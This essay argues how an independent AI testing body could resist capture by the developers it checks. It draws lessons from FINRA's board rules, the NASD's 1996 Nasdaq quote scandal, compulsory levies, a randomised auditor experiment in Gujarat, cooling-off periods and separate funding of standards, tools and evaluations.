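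Brokerage firms elect seven of FINRA's industry governors, and each firm may vote only for candidates from its own size class. This keeps the largest firms from filling every seat, though small firms have far less money to influence FINRA in other ways. Under the rules in FINRA's June *Election Notice* (2026), the other governors can end the term of a governor who no longer fits the seat's category, if keeping that person would upset the required balance. An AI testing body would need a similar rule, because an independent expert could take a paid advisory job with a developer a month after joining the board.

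### The scandal of 1996

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), had a supervisor and compulsory membership too, but still came under the influence of its most powerful members. These were the market makers, dealers who quote one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it, and keep the difference, called the spread. The NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market and was responsible for policing its dealers.

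In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, but dealers in 70 of the shares almost never used odd eighths. A dealer who would buy at $20 would therefore sell at $20.25 or more, not at $20.125. A customer who bought 1,000 shares at $20.25 and resold them at $20 lost $250, instead of the $125 they would have lost with the narrower spread.

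In an August 1996 order against the NASD, the SEC found that it had not properly investigated signs that market makers were coordinating their quotes, and that these firms had gained undue influence over its regulatory work. The NASD had meanwhile pursued small firms that used an automatic system to trade against the market makers, often at the market makers' expense. An AI testing body could similarly be lenient towards its dominant members and strict towards the firms that trouble them.

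The NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to give at least half its board seats to people from outside the industry, make its regulatory staff more independent, and spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. The case is strong evidence that compulsory fees and a government supervisor are not enough by themselves. It also shows why a supervisor matters, because the SEC could investigate the NASD and force it to change, and nobody would have that power over the Standards Authority.

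### Does a public majority make a regulator strict?

FINRA's board has 12 public governors, ten industry governors and a chief executive, so the public governors can win any vote if they all attend and agree. If one of them sides with the industry governors and the chief executive, the others lose 12 to 11. At the board's minimum size of 22, with 11 public governors, they would outnumber the industry governors but hold only half the seats.

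Public governors may also become less independent without breaking a rule. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, say that changing conflicts of interest among public members can gradually turn a board away from public priorities, which they call "composition drift". For example, an academic on an AI board might come to depend on a developer for research compute. A yearly declaration of funding, compute and shares would catch more of these ties than a check at appointment.

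An industry majority would take the public share of seats below the half that the NASD accepted after the 1996 scandal. There is an argument for giving the industry more seats, since people who run brokerage firms know which rules work and what they cost. Because changes to FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, the public majority depends on the SEC's willingness to defend it.

The existing majority has not satisfied FINRA's critics. According to Kahn, Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, said fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no firm "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to warn investors in this way, although SLCG thought at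 least 13 firms qualified. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it is not neutral.

Small firms complain that FINRA treats large firms more gently. In 2025, FINRA brought 127 fewer formal disciplinary actions than in 2024, but its actions against small firms rose by 27 per cent to 103, according to a law firm's count reported by The Daily Upside. This fits the complaint but doesn't prove it, because the figures don't show how often firms of each size broke the rules.

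Members also influence how a regulator investigates. In June 2026 FINRA published a review by two outside experts with 24 recommendations. Many of them would address complaints brokers have long made, according to The National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program*. FINRA would consult a firm before demanding information, require approval from senior staff, and let the firm challenge demands it considered too broad. It could not pursue some breaches more than five years old.

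These could be fair protections for a broker facing repeated or badly drafted requests, but they could be a serious problem for AI testing. If a developer's next model is 30 days from release, a week of consultation and two weeks of appeals would leave nine days for the test. A testing body could instead let developers appeal while testing continued.

### Compulsory levies

A mandatory levy prevents a developer from punishing the testers by withdrawing its money. Suppose six developers each give a testing body $20 million a year. If the payments are voluntary, a developer whose model fails a test can withdraw a sixth of the $120 million budget. If the law requires every developer that sells frontier models to pay, the testers can fail a model without losing any income.

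A pooled fund offers some of the same protection. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. It cites the collapse of the US energy company Enron as a warning about overseers who depend financially on the companies they check. Charitable money has helped to pay for AI assessments so far, but the article describes it as unpredictable and too small for a larger system. Pooling breaks the direct tie between a developer and its tester, but a developer could still leave the pool, so the payments need to be compulsory or at least fixed by contract for several years.

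Who sets the levy can matter as much as whether developers must pay it. Developers could weaken the tests by persuading the board to freeze the budget while models became more expensive to examine. A formula would make this harder, such as one that raised the levy as developers spent more on training. The government supervisor could also set a minimum levy.

FINRA's members cannot refuse to fund it, yet Warren still accuses it of serving them. She may be wrong, but a regulator funded by one industry can come to see that industry as its client even when no single firm can cut off the money. A levy therefore protects a testing body well against one angry developer, but much less against interests that all developers share.

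### Random assignment of auditors

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from Gujarat, in western India. The state required many polluting plants to have a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

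The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group went on choosing and paying its own auditors. For the other group:

- The researchers assigned the auditors at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- A separate team repeated a sample of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

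Under the usual system, the auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that some auditors were inventing acceptable results. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

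The random division of plants makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison between countries or industries. But the plants in the second group got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment achieved by itself. A simple calculation suggests why the changes might need each other. Suppose an auditor has found a serious problem. If it reports the problem, it loses future work worth L with probability q. If it hides the problem, a second team discovers this with probability r, and the auditor pays a penalty P. Considering only money, honesty is the better choice if

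r × P > q × L.

If an honest report gives the auditor a 50 per cent chance of losing $10 million of work, and a second team checks 20 per cent of audits, the penalty for a dishonest report has to exceed $25 million to deter it. A small testing firm could not pay that. Random assignment brings the chance of losing work for an honest report close to zero, so even a modest penalty is enough. But without repeat checks, an auditor who copies last year's report risks no penalty.

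The system used for pollution testing is harder to copy for AI. A second team can measure the same chimney the next day with a standard instrument, but two competent AI teams may get different results from the same model because they use different prompts or numbers of attempts. A disagreement would therefore not prove that one of them had cheated. The body would have to specify the method in detail and preserve the exact model version for the repeat test.

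There are also too few auditors for a meaningful draw. If only two teams could test a model for biological dangers, a developer would have an even chance of guessing its tester, and both teams would expect to be assigned to the same developer again. Accenture's entry and other new investment may ease the shortage, but a large consulting firm could also be selling other services to a developer, and the draw would then have to exclude it from testing that developer. Random assignment also requires a guaranteed right of access, or a developer could turn away a tester it disliked.

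The repeat check is probably the easiest part to adopt. A testing body could have a second team redo one test in five, chosen at random after the first team had submitted its report. This would be worthwhile even if developers still chose the first team.

### Limits on moving between jobs

An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to judge it leniently. A testing body can require a cooling-off period, during which former staff may not take a job with a company they tested, and can make new recruits sell their shares in developers. If the body bans a tester from the best-paid jobs in the field for a year, it will usually have to offer a higher salary or pay the tester during the waiting period.

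Financial regulation has never fully separated regulators from the industry they oversee. Dan Gallagher, one of the governors FINRA announced in January 2026, was an SEC commissioner from 2011 to 2015 and is now chief legal officer of the brokerage company Robinhood Markets. He therefore helps govern a regulator that his former agency supervises and that oversees his employer's industry. This breaks no rules, and he knows both regulation and the industry unusually well. But it would be unwise to fill the public seats with people who had moved, or hoped to move, from a regulator to the industry.

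Strict limits could do more harm in AI, because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced Colin Burns, its original choice to lead the government's AI testing centre, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. Excluding everyone who has ever worked for a developer would rule out many of the people who best understand how these models fail.

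Restricting which tasks former employees can do makes more sense. A former Anthropic employee could test OpenAI's models immediately but wait two years before testing Anthropic's. They might still feel sympathy for old colleagues or hostility to an old competitor, so at least one person with no history at either company should review the conclusions. Restrictions on later employment should be stricter for those who decide whether a model passes than for the engineers who maintain the testing software.

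### Paying for standards, equipment and tests separately

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare developers who pay their own evaluators with the companies that paid agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis, when many highly rated investments failed. They propose a more thorough change, in which three functions would be organisationally and financially separate: writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", building the testing infrastructure, and carrying out the evaluations.

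Only neutral funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications. The industry's money would go into shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that already produces AI benchmarks. All evaluators could then use the same tools instead of each paying to build its own.

Under this division, industry money goes where it is least likely to distort the result, because developers need reliable testing tools as much as testers do. No developer would pay the people who decide what a model must do to pass. If a testing system cost $100 million a year, with $10 million spent on specifications, $60 million on tools and $30 million on evaluations, governments and foundations would need to provide only $10 million a year to keep the specifications free of industry money.

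The evaluations would still need separate protection, because a strict specification is of little use if the developer can hire a lenient firm to apply it. A levy and an independent choice of testers would therefore complement the plan well. Seemingly neutral funders could also bias the specifications. Only a few funders support outside evaluations today, so a handful of foundations could have great influence, and a government might want to leave out dangers that embarrassed it. Several public and charitable funders with fixed multi-year commitments would be safer than a single funder.

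Shared infrastructure can cause disputes too. The Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades in US securities markets, belongs jointly to 29 self-regulatory organisations. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take control of it because this divided ownership had made it hard to manage, according to The National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. Its running costs had reached nearly $250 million a year before recent cuts, and a federal appeals court had struck down the arrangement for funding them. Under the proposal, the SEC would pay its own costs with money from Congress. Developers who jointly fund testing tools could have similar disputes over costs, and a delay in approving repairs could hold up every evaluator.

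Under the plan, security agencies as well as funders could threaten the testing body's independence. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect a frontier testing body to discover military secrets and become a prime target for spies. Security agencies would then have good reasons to restrict its reports, and the public might learn little about its findings. Allied governments may also hesitate to accept standards from an American body that American companies finance. Neutral funding would help reassure them. To limit secrecy, the body would need an agreement, made before it tested anything, on which findings it could keep secret, for how long, and who outside the security agencies could review that decision.
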